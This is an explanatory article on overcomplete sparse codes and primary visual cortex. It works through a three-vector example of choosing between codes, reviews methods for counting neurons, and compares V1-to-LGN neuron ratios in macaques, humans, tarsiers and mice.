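# Overcompleteness in primary visual cortex and in sparse codes

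## What does it mean for a visual code to be overcomplete?

An overcomplete code describes each input as a weighted sum of features, and has more features available than the input has dimensions. The idea comes from mathematics and signal processing. Since the 1990s, neuroscientists have also applied it to primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive visual signals. V1 has far more neurons than the part of the brain that supplies its input. One explanation is that V1 describes the image with a very large set of features but uses only a few of them at a time. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study artificial neural networks must choose how many features to allow, which makes V1 a tempting comparison.

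### From the retina to V1

Light excites photoreceptors in the retina, and their signals pass through intermediate cells to the retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Many of those axons end in the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a part of the thalamus, and LGN neurons send axons to V1. Lennie and Movshon (2005) write in *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway* that almost all visual information in primates reaches the cortex by this route. LGN neurons respond much like the ganglion cells that drive them, they report, so the big change in how neurons respond comes at the next step, in V1.

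Physiologists describe a visual neuron by its receptive field. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, defined this as the region of the retina or visual field where a stimulus can influence the cell's firing. The term now usually also covers which parts of the region excite the cell and which suppress it. In the LGN, these parts are concentric. An on-centre cell fires more when light falls on a small round centre and less when light falls on the ring around it, and an off-centre cell does the reverse. Since centre and surround oppose each other, uniform light has little effect, and the cell's firing follows local contrast much more than brightness. David Hubel, in his Nobel Prize lecture, gave the example of the sun going behind a cloud. The light coming off every object drops by a large factor, yet the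 response of such a cell hardly changes.

V1 neurons have quite different receptive fields. Hubel and Wiesel shone spots, slits and edges of light on a screen facing anaesthetised cats and recorded from 303 cortical cells. None had a concentric field. They classed 233 of them as simple cells, whose excitatory and inhibitory regions lie side by side with straight, parallel boundaries. A typical simple cell has a narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory flank on each side, and responds best to a bright slit that just fills the strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. An LGN cell responds about equally to a slit at any angle because its field is circular.

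The remaining 70 cells were complex. Many of these also preferred a slit at one orientation, but responded to it over a range of positions, and maps made with small spots did not predict what they would do. The models in this literature are mostly attempts to explain simple cells. (Monkeys are also less tidy than cats here. Lennie and Movshon describe a minority of V1 neurons, perhaps a tenth, that respond best to colour and generally have no preferred orientation.)

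A larger population of V1 neurons can represent the input from the LGN in a different way, but it cannot recover detail about the current image that was lost before that input reached V1.

### Images as weighted sums

The linear image model makes "describe in different terms" precise. Take a small patch of an image and write down the brightness of its pixels as a list of $n$ numbers, $x$. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels gives 256 numbers, so $x$ has 256 dimensions. (A list of the activities of $n$ LGN neurons would do equally well.) The model builds the patch by adding up fixed patterns in varying amounts:

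$$x = a_1\varphi_1 + a_2\varphi_2 + \dots + a_m\varphi_m = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\varphi_i$$

Each $\varphi_i$ is a pattern the same size as the patch, such as a bright bar at a particular place and angle. The set of patterns is called the dictionary, and each pattern is a dictionary element, also called an atom or basis function. The coefficient $a_i$ is the weight of pattern $i$ in a given image. The coefficients change from one image to the next while the dictionary stays fixed.

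In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field started from this equation and had a computer learn the patterns from photographs of natural scenes. Most of the learned patterns were localised and oriented, rather like the receptive fields of simple cells. Modellers map the equation onto the brain by matching each dictionary element to one neuron's receptive field and its coefficient to that neuron's activity, as Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues explain in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023).

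Treating a neuron's receptive field as its dictionary element is slightly inaccurate, though mostly harmless. The receptive field describes which images drive the neuron, whereas the dictionary element describes what the neuron's activity adds to the rebuilt image. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, distinguish these as analysis and synthesis, and warn against confusing them. Olshausen and Field checked how much the two differ in their own model by probing its units with single spots of light, much as a physiologist would. The receptive fields were very similar to the dictionary elements, but the units were somewhat more selective in what they responded to.

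A dictionary spans the input space if every possible $x$ is a weighted sum of its elements. Its elements are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A complete code has exactly $n$ linearly independent elements, which span the space and give every input exactly one description. Single pixels form a complete code in which element $i$ is a patch with pixel $i$ lit and all the others dark, and the coefficients are the pixel values. A standard set of $n$ sine and cosine waves also forms a complete code.

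A code for $n$-dimensional inputs is overcomplete if its dictionary spans the input space and has $m > n$ elements. At least one element is then a weighted sum of others, and every input has infinitely many exact descriptions. The overcompleteness ratio is $m/n$. Chen and colleagues mention two easy ways to get such a dictionary. One is to sample more finely, for example by adding waves at frequencies between the standard ones; sampling four times as finely gives a ratio of about 4. The other is to merge two complete dictionaries of different kinds, so that a signal containing a steady tone and a sharp click can have a short description of each part.

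(The vocabulary is not uniform. Olshausen and Field use "complete" for any set that spans the image space, however many elements it has. Here it always means exactly $n$ linearly independent elements.)

A code is sparse if only a few of its coefficients differ from zero for any one input. Sparseness and overcompleteness can each occur without the other. The pixel code of a photograph of the night sky is complete and quite sparse, since most pixels are black. Conversely, a code that uses an overcomplete dictionary can easily make every element active. *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, a study of mouse V1, finds that a single natural image activates only a small percentage of neurons. This is good evidence of sparse activity, but it does not show how many different features those neurons represent.

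### Three vectors in the plane

The smallest interesting case has an input of two dimensions and a dictionary of three elements, so that one can do everything by hand. Let the elements be arrows of length 1 in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

$$\varphi_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad \varphi_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \varphi_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Any two of these three elements span the plane, so the code with all three is overcomplete, with a ratio of 3/2. We can think of each element as belonging to one model neuron.

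Let the input be the 60-degree arrow itself, $x = \varphi_2$. The obvious description is $(0, 1, 0)$: neuron 2 is active and the other two are silent. But $\varphi_1 + \varphi_3 = \varphi_2$, as adding the coordinates shows, so $(1, 0, 1)$ works just as well. In fact one can take away any amount $t$ of $\varphi_2$ and put back the same amount of $\varphi_1$ and of $\varphi_3$. Every code of the form

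$$(t,\; 1-t,\; t)$$

rebuilds the input exactly, whatever $t$ is, and there are no other exact codes. The accuracy of the reconstruction therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of $t$ to another. Something else has to choose.

One old and convenient rule is to take the code with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Here that sum is

$$t^2 + (1-t)^2 + t^2 = 3t^2 - 2t + 1,$$

which is smallest at $t = 1/3$. The code is $(1/3, 2/3, 1/3)$, with all three neurons active. A second rule is to take the smallest sum of absolute values, $2|t| + |1-t|$. For $t$ between 0 and 1 this equals $1 + t$. For negative $t$ it equals $1 - 3t$, and for $t$ above 1 it equals $3t - 1$. The minimum is at $t = 0$, and the code is $(0, 1, 0)$.

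| $t$ | Code | Active neurons | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | **2/3** | 4/3 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3 | 3/4 | 3/2 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The image and the dictionary are the same in every row, but neuron 1 is active under the first rule and silent under the second. This could not happen in a complete code, where the dictionary and the image together determine every coefficient. An overcomplete code allows more than one description of the same image, so a model of V1 must specify how one is selected, as well as list the features, to predict which neurons will fire.

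The two rules differ for a geometric reason. The exact codes form a straight line in the three-dimensional space of coefficients. Minimising the sum of squares is like expanding a sphere around the origin until it touches that line. The sphere is the same in every direction, so it does not favour points on the axes. The points with a given sum of absolute values form an octahedron whose corners lie on the axes, where only one coefficient is nonzero. As the octahedron grows, it first meets the line at a corner.

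A code could also have no selection rule, with each neuron just measuring how well its own element matches the input. The match is the inner product (multiply corresponding coordinates and add), and here the three inner products are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. Using these as coefficients gives a sum of $1.5\,\varphi_2$, which is 50% longer than the input, because the three elements overlap and the code counts the same content more than once. This is what Chen and colleagues meant by the difference between analysis and synthesis. Their general formula for the least-squares code corrects for the overlap, which in this symmetrical dictionary just means multiplying every response by 2/3. That gives $(1/3, 2/3, 1/3)$ again. The length is now right, but every neuron whose element overlaps with the input is still active.

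The same thing happens in dictionaries of realistic size. Chen and colleagues built a test signal from one element of a large overcomplete dictionary, but its least-squares description used many elements. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) attributes this to a kind of averaging, in which the solution draws on the whole dictionary and smooths out the contribution of each element. Minimising absolute values tends to give much sparser codes. It finds the description with the fewest active elements here, but it doesn't always do so, and how a model should choose a description is a separate question.

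### Counting neurons and counting features

The three-vector example and most models of V1 have one neuron per dictionary element by construction. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss*, for example, defines the degree of overcompleteness of its V1 model as the number of neurons divided by the dimension of the signal. This definition works in a model, where the modeller sets both numbers, but it causes problems when people apply it to the brain.

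The neuron ratio is the number of V1 neurons divided by the number of LGN neurons, both of which anatomists can count. Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008) put it at 100 to 300. This ratio is not necessarily the overcompleteness ratio, but some papers relate overcompleteness to cell counts. *Coding static natural images using spiking event times* infers that V1 is far more overcomplete than the retina from the numbers of ganglion cells and V1 neurons in humans. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes (2012), in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing*, define overcompleteness as having more coding units than input units, and illustrate it with anatomical ratios for the cat and the macaque.

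But the neuron ratio can be much larger than the overcompleteness ratio. Suppose two input neurons carry the two coordinates of an arrow in the plane, and 200 neurons read from them. If all 200 prefer different directions, both ratios are 100. If instead 100 of them copy the first coordinate and the other 100 copy the second, the neuron ratio is still 100, but there are only two distinct features, so the overcompleteness ratio is 1 and the code is merely complete.

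Copying like this would be useful because neurons are noisy, and averaging 100 copies with independent noise makes the typical error ten times smaller. Doi and Lewicki (2004), in *Sparse Coding of Natural Images Using an Overcomplete Set*, argue that a noisy population should keep some redundancy because it has no other way to counter the noise. V1 neurons are not exact copies of a few templates, but some of the surplus could still be there for reliability. A plain count of neurons also includes cells, such as complex cells, that do not each represent a fixed pattern in a weighted sum.

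The number of input dimensions is also hard to determine by counting. Olshausen and Field's 1996 model had 192 dictionary elements for patches of 256 pixels. That ratio of 0.75 understates the code's overcompleteness, because they had first filtered the photographs in a way that weakened the finest detail, so the patches varied appreciably in fewer than 256 independent ways. They therefore compare the number of elements with the number of "meaningful" input dimensions, which has to be estimated. Similarly, if neighbouring LGN cells carry partly overlapping signals, the effective dimension of the input to V1 is smaller than the number of LGN cells, and the overcompleteness ratio could in principle be higher than the neuron ratio. A neuron ratio in the hundreds therefore allows for a highly overcomplete code but does not by itself establish one.

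Olshausen and Field made overcompleteness an explicit hypothesis about V1 in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Their argument rested partly on cell counts and partly on the prediction that neurons in a sparse, overcomplete code should respond nonlinearly. In the three-vector example, the rule that minimises absolute values gives the code $(1, 0, 0)$ for $\varphi_1$ alone and $(0, 0, 1)$ for $\varphi_3$ alone. If the neurons were linear, showing both together would give $(1, 0, 1)$. But the combined input is $\varphi_2$, so the code is $(0, 1, 0)$. The two neurons that responded to the parts fall silent, and the remaining one responds instead. This does not happen under the least-squares rule, because its coefficients add. Olshausen and Field proposed that nonlinearities of this general sort might explain the weak ones that physiologists had found in simple cells, and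 that they should also appear as interactions between neurons when an animal views natural scenes.

Researchers can agree that V1 is overcomplete but disagree about why. Turner and colleagues remark that researchers had often simply assumed that sparse, overcomplete codes have a computational advantage. In the chapter *V1 and information coding*, Zhaoping Li accepts that V1 is overcomplete but argues that its surplus of features is unlikely to be there to make the code more efficient, because most of the redundancy in visual input lies in simple pairwise correlations and the retina has already removed much of it. On this view, the surplus must serve some other function in vision.

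## How many V1 neurons are there for each thalamic neuron?

Published averages for the macaque range from about 130 to 244 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron. The mouse has roughly 28, and one estimate for humans is 356. Some of this variation is real, because species differ and, within one animal, the ratio is several times higher at the centre of vision than at the edge. The rest comes from the counting. A macaque's V1 has hundreds of millions of neurons, so anatomists count a small sample and multiply, and any error in the multiplier makes the ratio wrong too.

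### Ways of counting neurons

The quickest way to estimate the number of neurons in V1 is to count those in a narrow column running from the surface of the cortex to the white matter, calculate the number per square millimetre of surface, and multiply by V1's surface area. A long-standing value for primates is 195,000 neurons per square millimetre. This method assumes that the density measured in a few places holds throughout V1. The area is also hard to measure because V1 is folded, and tissue shrinks when it is prepared for the microscope. The value of 195,000 includes a correction for 18% shrinkage, so any error in that correction carries over to totals calculated from it.

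The samples usually come from thin slices, and slicing cuts some nuclei in two. Both pieces can turn up in a count, one in each of two neighbouring slices, so the raw number is too high. Williams and Rakic (1988), in *Elimination of Neurons from the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus of Rhesus Monkeys*, dealt with this by multiplying their raw counts by a correction factor:

$$N_{\text{corrected}} = N_{\text{raw}} \times \frac{t}{t + S - 2b}$$

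Here $t$ is the thickness of the slice, $S$ is the average diameter of a nucleus, and $b$ is the thickness of the thinnest sliver of a nucleus that an observer can see. A nucleus is visible if its centre lies inside the slice or just outside it. The centres of visible nuclei occupy a band of depth $t + S - 2b$, but only those within the slice's thickness $t$ belong to the slice.

Williams and Rakic set $b$ at 1 µm and cut much of their material into slices 35 µm thick. If the nuclei were 8 µm across, for example, the factor would be 35/41, and the raw count would be 17% too high. In a slice 8 µm thick, it would be 75% too high. The correction therefore matters much more in thin slices, and its accuracy depends on the measurement of $S$. It also doesn't account for cells that the observer overlooks. Williams and Rakic thought an observer could miss 10% of the cells in a crowded field even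 at high magnification, so they traced each cell on a video monitor.

Three-dimensional counting avoids the correction. The anatomist cuts thicker slices and focuses down through each one, counting a neuron only when the top of its nucleus comes into focus inside a small imaginary box. Each nucleus has only one top, so the anatomist never counts it twice, whatever its size or shape. The anatomist then estimates the total by dividing the count by the share of the slices examined, the share of each slice's area that the boxes cover, and the share of its thickness that they cover.

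The main weakness of this counting method is its reliance on slice thickness. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex*, cut slices at 50 µm, but the slices had shrunk to an average of 16.8 µm by the time they were measured. The counting boxes were 10 µm tall, so they covered about 60% of the thickness. Using the original 50 µm would put the coverage at 20% and give about three times the true number of neurons. Shrinkage can also be uneven and crowd cells towards one face of the slice. This biases the count because anatomists normally leave a margin uncounted at the top and bottom, where the blade may have damaged cells. Miller and colleagues checked their slices for uneven spread and did not find it.

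The isotropic fractionator method can also count neurons without slices. A technician cuts out V1 and grinds it in a detergent solution until only loose nuclei remain. A dye marks the DNA in every nucleus, and a NeuN antibody marks the nuclei of neurons. Because the suspension is well mixed, counting the nuclei in a few drops gives their concentration, and multiplying by the total volume gives the number of cells. Uneven density in the original tissue therefore doesn't affect the count. But grinding may destroy some nuclei, and the antibody misses some neurons, both of which make the count too low. The method also loses all record of which layer each neuron came from, which makes it harder to decide which neurons should count toward the code.

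Miller and colleagues compared the methods on the brain of one chimpanzee. They flattened V1 of the right hemisphere, divided it into 61 pieces, ground them up, and counted the nuclei both by eye and with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts particles as they pass a laser. They sliced the left hemisphere and counted the cells in three dimensions.

| Method | Hemisphere | All cells (millions) | Neurons (millions) | Neurons per mm³ |
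|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved tissue, counted by eye | Right | 998 | 652 | 126,000 |
| Dissolved tissue, counted by machine | Right | 1,016 | 665 | 128,000 |
| Three-dimensional counting in slices | Left | 961 | 695 | 146,000 |

The neuron totals are within 7% of each other, which is reassuring because the two methods have such different weaknesses. But they agree this closely partly because two differences offset each other. The slices gave a neuron density about 15% higher than the dissolved tissue did, but a V1 volume about 9% smaller. The slices all came from the left hemisphere of one animal and the dissolved tissue all came from the right, so we can't tell whether the differences come from the methods or the hemispheres.

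Density times area can be checked against the count from the same chimpanzee. Its right V1 had a volume of 5,275 mm³ and an average thickness of 1.8 mm, so its area was about 2,930 mm². At 195,000 neurons per square millimetre, that gives 571 million neurons, 12 to 14% fewer than Miller and colleagues counted in that tissue. The old density value seems close but somewhat low, at least for this animal.

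### Two averages for the macaque

The LGN is the easier half of the ratio. It is small and compact, and Williams and Rakic found that an adult rhesus monkey has about 1.43 million neurons in it on each side, with a margin of 90,000. They also mention that more than 90% of these neurons project only to V1. That makes the macaque a convenient species for this comparison, because almost the whole LGN population really is input to V1. (The count has to come from animals past mid-gestation. A fetal macaque starts with about 2.2 million LGN neurons and loses 800,000 of them well before birth.)

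Suner and Rakic (1996), in *Numerical relationship between neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus and primary visual cortex*, used a three-dimensional method to count neurons in both structures in ten hemispheres from five rhesus monkeys. They found 1.4 ± 0.2 million neurons in the LGN and 341 ± 54 million in V1 per hemisphere. Dividing the V1 count by the LGN count gives 244 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron.

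In 1984, Connolly and Van Essen estimated a much lower average, about 130 to 1. If their monkeys also had about 1.4 million LGN neurons, this implies 182 million neurons in V1, little more than half of what Suner and Rakic found. The disagreement would then be almost entirely about V1, as one would expect, since V1 is larger and harder to sample. Different density values could account for a good part of it. The chimpanzee slices give about 263,000 neurons per square millimetre, a third more than the traditional 195,000. The remaining difference might come from the size of V1 in the particular animals. Suner and Rakic's figure is probably the better guide to the macaque average, because one team counted both structures in the same hemispheres with a method that needs no correction for split nuclei.

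The ratio will vary around 244 from one monkey to another. Suner and Rakic's two counts each vary by about 15% between hemispheres and are only weakly correlated ($r = 0.29$). If the ± values are standard deviations, the ratio should vary by about 18%, so a typical hemisphere would have a ratio between 200 and 290.

Suner and Rakic think the weak correlation suggests that the brain may fix the two numbers independently, or through several separate influences. Ten hemispheres are too few to say much about this. Even if they came from ten different animals instead of five, a correlation of 0.29 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. In all five monkeys, the side with the larger LGN also had the larger V1, which suggests that the two are related. If they were unrelated, this would happen about one time in 32. Williams and Rakic also mention an experiment in which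 they reduced the number of LGN neurons during development and found a matching reduction in visual cortex.

Evidence from human brains supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Size Variations in Human Visual Cortex, Lateral Geniculate Nucleus, and Optic Tract*, Andrews, Halpern and Purves (1997) measured 15 brains at autopsy and found that the parts of the visual pathway vary two- to threefold in size between people, and vary together. They measured areas and volumes, so this is only indirect evidence about neurons. But a correlation is much easier to detect when the quantities vary threefold than when they vary by 15%, and Suner and Rakic attributed their low correlation to the small differences between their monkeys. Most likely, V1 and the LGN do grow together, loosely, and five monkeys of similar size could not show it.

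### Why the ratio is highest at the fovea

The ratio varies widely within each V1. Connolly and Van Essen found fewer than 100 V1 neurons per LGN neuron for the far edge of the visual field, and nearly 1,000 for the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Both figures can fit with an average of 130. For example, if 5% of LGN neurons serve central vision with 800 V1 neurons each, and the other 95% have 95 each, the average is 0.05 × 800 + 0.95 × 95, or about 130. The 5% that serve central vision would then have 31% of the V1 neurons.

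The fovea has many more LGN neurons to begin with. *A method to estimate the number of neurons supporting visual orientation discrimination* gives formulas for the number of LGN neurons per square degree of visual field at an eccentricity of $E$ degrees, meaning $E$ degrees away from the centre of gaze. There is one for the parvocellular layers, which have small cells, and one for the magnocellular layers, which have large cells:

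$$N_P = 1{,}011{,}688\,(2.9144 + E)^{-2.6798}$$

$$N_M = 2{,}620.2\,\big(5.5638 + (E - 1.8322)^2\big)^{-0.8012}$$

Adding the two gives about 58,000 LGN neurons per square degree at the centre of gaze, 9,000 at 3 degrees and 1,150 at 10 degrees, a fiftyfold drop. If every LGN neuron had the same share of V1, the number of V1 neurons per square degree would also fall fiftyfold, and the ratio of V1 to LGN neurons would be the same everywhere. The ratio can be higher at the fovea only if the number of V1 neurons per square degree falls more steeply than that.

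Anatomists have found this in more than one species. *Magnification in striate cortex and retinal ganglion cell layer of owl monkey* (1977) compares magnification, the relative size of the neural representation of a piece of the visual field, in the retina and in V1 (striate cortex is another name for V1). Magnification falls off more steeply in V1, so central vision has a much larger share of V1 cells than of retinal ganglion cells. The relation between the two is a power function:

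$$M_{\text{V1}} \propto M_{\text{retina}}^{\,k}$$

Since V1 falls off faster, $k$ must be greater than 1. The number of V1 neurons per ganglion cell is then proportional to $M_{\text{retina}}^{\,k-1}$, which is largest where ganglion cells are most densely packed. In the macaque, too, the fovea has more cortex per ganglion cell than the periphery. Undercounting ganglion cells at the fovea, where they are difficult to count, would not explain the whole effect, because the macaque discrepancy persists out to 25 to 50 degrees, where this difficulty does not arise.

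If each square millimetre of V1 has about the same number of neurons, the local ratio of V1 to LGN neurons depends only on how many LGN neurons supply that square millimetre. At 195,000 V1 neurons per square millimetre, a ratio of about 1,000, as in the fovea, means that 195 LGN neurons supply each square millimetre, while a ratio of 100 means that 1,950 do.

*Contrast response in a comprehensive network model of macaque V1* uses a cortical magnification of about 2 mm per degree at 5 degrees from the centre of gaze. A square degree there covers 2 × 2 = 4 mm² of V1 and so contains about 780,000 V1 neurons. The two LGN formulas give about 4,250 LGN neurons for the same square degree, so the local ratio is about 184 to 1. Only the first digit of this ratio is reliable, because the figures come from different laboratories and partly from different species of macaque. As expected, the ratio falls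 between the extremes for the fovea and the far periphery.

The network model needs a narrower count, of the magnocellular input to one hypercolumn, a block of V1 about 0.5 mm on each side that contains neurons for every orientation at one place in the visual field. At 5 degrees, half a millimetre corresponds to a quarter of a degree, so one hypercolumn covers 1/16 of a square degree. With about 160 magnocellular LGN neurons per square degree, each hypercolumn receives direct input from only about 10 of them, five on-centre and five off-centre. A calculation from retinal ganglion cells gives 9. The same block has nearly 50,000 neurons at the usual density, so the ratio to magnocellular input alone is close to 5,000 to 1. The ratio depends so much on which populations are counted that it is hard to interpret when they aren't specified.

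The expansion comes almost entirely at V1. At 3 degrees from the centre of gaze, the method for orientation discrimination estimates 6,500 retinal ganglion cells and 9,000 LGN neurons per square degree.

### Larger primates have higher ratios

The neuron ratio also rises with the size of the animal. A scaling law dating from 2001 relates the two populations across 23 species of haplorhine primates, the group that contains tarsiers, monkeys, apes and humans. If $n$ is the number of LGN neurons and $N$ the number of V1 neurons, both in millions, then

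$$N = 161\,n^{3/2}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{N}{n} = 161\sqrt{n}.$$

The tarsier, a primate with a brain of about 3 cm³, has 87 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, and humans have 356. The ratio grows as the square root of the number of LGN neurons, $n$, so this fourfold difference corresponds to a roughly seventeenfold difference in $n$.

The law uses totals for both hemispheres, whereas the macaque counts above are for one. It is easy to get this wrong, because the neuron ratio of a single hemisphere is the same as that of the whole brain, and nothing looks amiss if one mixes them up. With 2.86 million LGN neurons in the two hemispheres together, the law predicts a macaque ratio of 272, which is about 12% above Suner and Rakic's 244. Putting in the one-sided count of 1.43 million would give 193. (For one hemisphere the coefficient should be 228 instead of 161.)

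The proposed explanation for the power of 3/2 starts from the number of positions an animal can tell apart. An animal has about as many LGN neurons as retinal ganglion cells, and we can think of each LGN neuron as a pixel. If an eye has $n$ pixels, the number of pixels along any line across its visual field is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. To keep all the positions the eye can distinguish, V1 needs a number of local groups of neurons proportional to $n$.

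Each group also has to report the orientation of an edge at its position. One finds the tilt of a short line by comparing the positions of its two ends, so the smallest detectable tilt is about one pixel divided by the length of the line in pixels. An eye whose pixels are twice as fine can detect tilts half as large. V1 represents orientation by which neuron in the group fires, so to keep this extra precision it needs more neurons in each group, in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Altogether

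$$N \propto n \times \sqrt{n} = n^{3/2}.$$

An animal with four times as many LGN neurons would need four times as many positions and twice as many orientations at each, so it would have eight times as many V1 neurons and its neuron ratio would double. V1 neurons also differ in properties such as which eye drives them and which direction of movement they prefer. These properties don't change the exponent, because two eyes or two opposite directions need only two populations, however sharp the animal's vision is.

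If this argument is right, the extra V1 neurons of a large primate are not copies of each other. But it assumes that V1 preserves all the precision about orientation that the retina makes available. It implies that human V1 distinguishes about four times as many orientations at each position as tarsier V1 does, and neuron counts cannot test this. The slope is also not specific to vision. The volume of the whole neocortex rises with the volume of the whole thalamus in much the same way, and most of the neocortex has nothing to do with the orientation of edges. The same arithmetic could apply throughout the neocortex if every area has some kind of map and extracts a continuous property at each point of it, but this is a conjecture about areas whose maps nobody has described.

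There is a more basic worry about the numbers. Nobody counted V1 neurons in 23 species to get this law. The estimates come from volumes, through three separate relations, in which $v$ is the volume of the LGN and $V$ the volume of V1 in cubic millimetres:

$$V = 14.61\,v^{1.125}, \qquad n = 0.071\,v^{0.659}, \qquad N = 0.232\,V^{0.902}$$

Solving the middle relation for $v$ and substituting gives an exponent of 1.125 × 0.902 / 0.659, or 1.54, which is close to 3/2. The last relation again comes from multiplying density by area. It assumes 195,000 neurons beneath every square millimetre of V1 in every primate, adjusted for the slightly thicker cortex of larger brains.

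The result is sensitive to the middle relation, for the LGN. Its exponent is 0.659 with a margin of 0.06, and moving it by that amount in either direction changes the final exponent to about 1.41 or 1.69. That range is wider than the published 1.54 with its margin of 0.07. An exponent of exactly 3/2 therefore fits the data, but a theory that predicted 1.4 would have fit about as well.

Collins, Leitch and colleagues (2012), in *Faster scaling of visual neurons in cortical areas relative to subcortical structures*, analyzed neuron numbers in 11 species of non-human primate. They found that V1 and the LGN both gain mass faster than they gain neurons, so larger primates have fewer neurons per gram in these structures. This is a reason to distrust neuron numbers inferred from volumes. The three-halves law partly allows for this, since in the relations above doubling the volume of the LGN adds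 only 58% more neurons, and doubling the volume of V1 adds 87%. But the law applies the same relations to every species, and if real animals depart from them, the error carries over into the exponent.

In the recount, Collins and colleagues still found that V1 gains neurons much faster than the LGN does, so larger primates do have more V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, as the law implies. Any exponent well above 1 would give this result, so it does not show that the exponent is 3/2.

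The same work found that V1 has about 36% of all the neurons in the cerebral cortex, and that this share stays fairly constant from small primates to large ones. V1 also outgrows the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives input from the retina, and Collins and colleagues point out that the auditory cortex likewise outgrows the structures beneath it. So in a large monkey with a high neuron ratio, the whole cortex has expanded and V1 has kept its share, rather than growing at the expense of other areas. If the explanation for the high ratio concerns only the orientation of edges, the expansion of the rest of the cortex would be a coincidence, unless the explanation can be extended to other areas in the way the conjecture about maps proposes.

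### The mouse

Rodents have much lower ratios than monkeys. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* reports an average of about 476,000 neurons in V1 of one hemisphere, with a spread of 137,000 between animals. Williams and Rakic cite an earlier count of 17,000 LGN neurons in the mouse at one month of age. Together these counts give a ratio of 28 to 1, or between 20 and 36 to 1 given the spread in V1. They come from different laboratories some three decades apart, so the true ratio could well lie outside that range. V1 also contains a much smaller share of cortical neurons in mice (9%) than in primates (36%).

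Surprisingly, the primate law also predicts the mouse's ratio correctly. With 34,000 LGN neurons in both hemispheres, it predicts a ratio of 30. This match could be luck, since it involves a single species and the counts are so uncertain. The coefficient of 161 also comes only from haplorhine primates, and different groups of mammals can follow the same power with quite different coefficients.

| Animal | V1 neurons per LGN neuron | Basis |
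|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 28 | Separate counts of V1 and the LGN |
| Tarsier | 87 | Volumes, through the scaling relations |
| Macaque, average | about 130 | Connolly and Van Essen |
| Macaque, average | about 244 | Three-dimensional counts by Suner and Rakic |
| Macaque, far periphery to fovea | under 100 to nearly 1,000 | Connolly and Van Essen |
| Human | 356 | Volumes, through the scaling relations |

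The range of 100 to 300 that Turner and colleagues give for V1 includes both macaque averages. It is too low for the macaque fovea and probably for humans. It is several times too high for the mouse, the species in which physiologists recorded the sparse responses to natural images described earlier.

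## How overcomplete does the neuron count make the code?

With 244 V1 neurons for each LGN neuron, the code could be almost 500 times overcomplete or hardly overcomplete at all, depending on which cells count as features and what counts as an input dimension. Recordings from thousands of neurons at once show that mouse V1 activity spreads over hundreds of dimensions or more, but the number of dimensions is not the number of dictionary elements either.

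### From 244 neurons to a number of features

A short formula connects the two ratios:

$$\frac{m}{n} = 244 \times \frac{f}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the number of distinct features per V1 neuron and $d$ is the number of independent input dimensions per LGN neuron. If each V1 neuron had its own feature and each LGN neuron carried its own dimension, $f$ and $d$ would both be 1 and the code would be 244 times overcomplete. The ratio is lower if $f$ is smaller, and higher if $d$ is smaller, for example because the signals of neighbouring LGN cells overlap.

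**Inhibitory neurons.** About a quarter of the neurons in layer 4Cα, the part of macaque V1 that receives magnocellular input, are inhibitory. In the sparse coding model of *Optimal E:I ratio for coding fidelity*, only the excitatory neurons carry the code, and the inhibitory ones help to compute it by keeping the excitatory ones sparse. If V1 worked like this, and a quarter of its neurons were inhibitory in every layer, 183 of the 244 would count. (The model itself coded images best with six excitatory neurons for each inhibitory one, which would leave 209.)

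Real inhibitory neurons respond to images, so leaving them out of the count is a judgement about their role. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed recordings from mouse V1, three of which had labels on the inhibitory cells. In one of the strongest patterns of activity, about 75% of the inhibitory neurons changed in the same direction, while the other neurons split evenly between the two directions. This fits the idea that inhibitory cells play a supporting role better than the idea that each represents a separate feature, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

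The layers of V1 work partly in series. If a neuron in layer 4 detects a vertical edge and passes the result to a neuron in another layer that also signals the edge, a count of all layers includes that feature twice. Some neurons also send signals within the circuit, such as those in layer 6 that send axons back to the LGN and up to layer 4, as *Sublaminar organization of corticogeniculate neurons in layer 6 of macaque striate cortex* describes. One could therefore count only the neurons that send signals on to other cortical areas. If, for illustration, these were half of the total, the figure of 244 would fall to 122.

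**ON and OFF cells.** A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so it takes two cells to carry a number that can be positive or negative. An on-centre and an off-centre LGN cell at the same place can do this for local contrast, and two simple cells with opposite patterns can do it for a coefficient. *Coding static natural images using spiking event times* treats a population of such pairs as exactly equivalent to half as many cells with signed outputs.

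The fair comparison merges the pairs in both the LGN and V1, which leaves the ratio at 244. Merging them in the LGN alone would double it to 488, and merging them in V1 alone would halve it to 122. The comparison assumes that the cells in each pair match exactly. However, in the network model of macaque V1 that supplied the earlier hypercolumn estimate, the OFF cells sit at the centres of triangles formed by the ON cells, so they sample slightly different places and five pairs carry somewhat more than five dimensions.

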